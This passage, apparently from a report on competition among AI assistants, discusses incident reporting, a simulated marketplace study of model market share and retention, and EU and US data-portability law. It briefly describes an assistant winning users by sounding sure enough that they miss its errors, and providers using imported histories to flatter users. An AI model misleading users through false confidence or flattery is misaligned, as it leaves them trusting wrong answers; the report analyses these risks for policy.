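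### Making failures known

Incident reports let users learn from harm to others, but counting incidents alone puts the providers that search hardest at a disadvantage. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that hadn't searched could have reported none. Reports therefore need to include how many conversations the provider examined and how it chose them. A provider that finds 20 serious failures in a million conversations has a lower rate than one that finds one in 10,000, although a rate based on one case is very uncertain.

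Researchers can also simulate how users' experiences would shape a market. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, had ten simulated users choose among language models to answer factual questions. At each step, five of the users asked a question, usually choosing a model that had answered them well before but sometimes trying another. They then became more or less likely to choose that model again, depending on whether its answer was correct. Six models competed for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100.

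In one run, Qwen3 joined late. It had scored highest when each model answered all the questions separately, and it got 36% of the questions after it joined. In the other run, Qwen3 was there from the start and DeepSeek V3.2, a middling model, joined late. Qwen3 got 58% of the questions in the second half of that run, though the same seven models were competing. If shares had matched the models' test scores, Qwen3 would have had 29%. DeepSeek got about 12% in both runs. Starting early seems to have helped the best model a great deal, but with only ten users, some of the difference may be chance.

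Kim and colleagues also propose measuring retention, the share of a user's next questions that go to a model after she first tries it. If she chooses it for six of her next ten questions, retention is 60%. Retention shows whether users come back or leave after a bad experience, which a single vote on Arena can't show.

The simulation assumes that users see at once whether each answer is correct, which is a serious weakness when judging whether they benefit. If assistant A is right 60% of the time and users notice 80% of its errors, it seems right in 68% of cases. If assistant B is right only 50% of the time but sounds so sure that users notice only 40% of its errors, it seems right in 80% of cases, so B would win the market. Researchers could run the simulation once with users who notice every error and again with users who miss errors at realistic rates. If an assistant gained users only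 in the second run, the gain would come from its appeal.

Kim and colleagues suggest checking their method by comparing simulated rankings with real download counts or market shares. A close match would show that the simulation predicts popularity. Researchers would still need outcome measures like those in the shopping study to learn whether popular models also help people more.

### Leaving without starting again

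A user leaving an assistant that remembers her can avoid much of the work of starting over by taking her history with her. If a transfer cut the five hours of explaining in the earlier example to half an hour, she would recover the time in three weeks instead of thirty. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, adds that she could compare the real quality of competing assistants if they had the same information about her. Otherwise the old one may seem better only because it has more information about her.

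Moving data between assistants became easier in 2026. In *Make the switch* (2026), Google announced tools for importing memories and chat history into Gemini. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, Meta also accepts chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant remembers. Exporting can still be slow. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours.

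The law gives users only partial support. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to obtain their personal data and have it sent directly to another service. Downloads are common but direct transfers remain rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) from the Data Transfer Initiative, which builds tools for moving personal data. The blog post *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) adds that the right covers data that users provided or that a service observed, but not what it inferred or generated. Users who switch could therefore lose what an assistant has inferred about them, which may be the hardest part to rebuild.

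The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires continuous, real-time transfers, but only from the services of large companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. No AI assistant was among those services when Bendinelli wrote in December 2025. In its *DMA Review* (2026), the Commission proposed no change to the act but said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the act already covers. In the United States, Utah's portability law took effect in July 2026, but it applies to social media services (Utah Code, *Data portability requirements*, 2026).

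Business customers have somewhat stronger rights. The EU Data Act covers software that companies use over the internet, which should include many workplace assistants. Providers can require at most two months' notice before a customer switches, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for switching, according to Penningtons Law's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*.

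Users also need other assistants they can switch to. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that the Commission ordered Meta to let other companies' assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge, a decision Meta said it would appeal. In July 2026 the Commission also set binding rules for how Google must open Android to competing assistants. These measures protect users' outside options, and portability rules make switching easier.

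Portability puts privacy at risk, because a complete chat history may reveal a person's illnesses, debts and politics. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations on the user's device and lets the user remove them before a transfer. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that even the downloaded file could endanger someone who has to pass a checkpoint in a conflict zone. The tool requires users to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, so few people are likely to use it in its present form.

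A user's imported history can also help a new provider flatter her. Easy transfers will therefore do the most good where delayed ratings or outside tests help her judge the new assistant.
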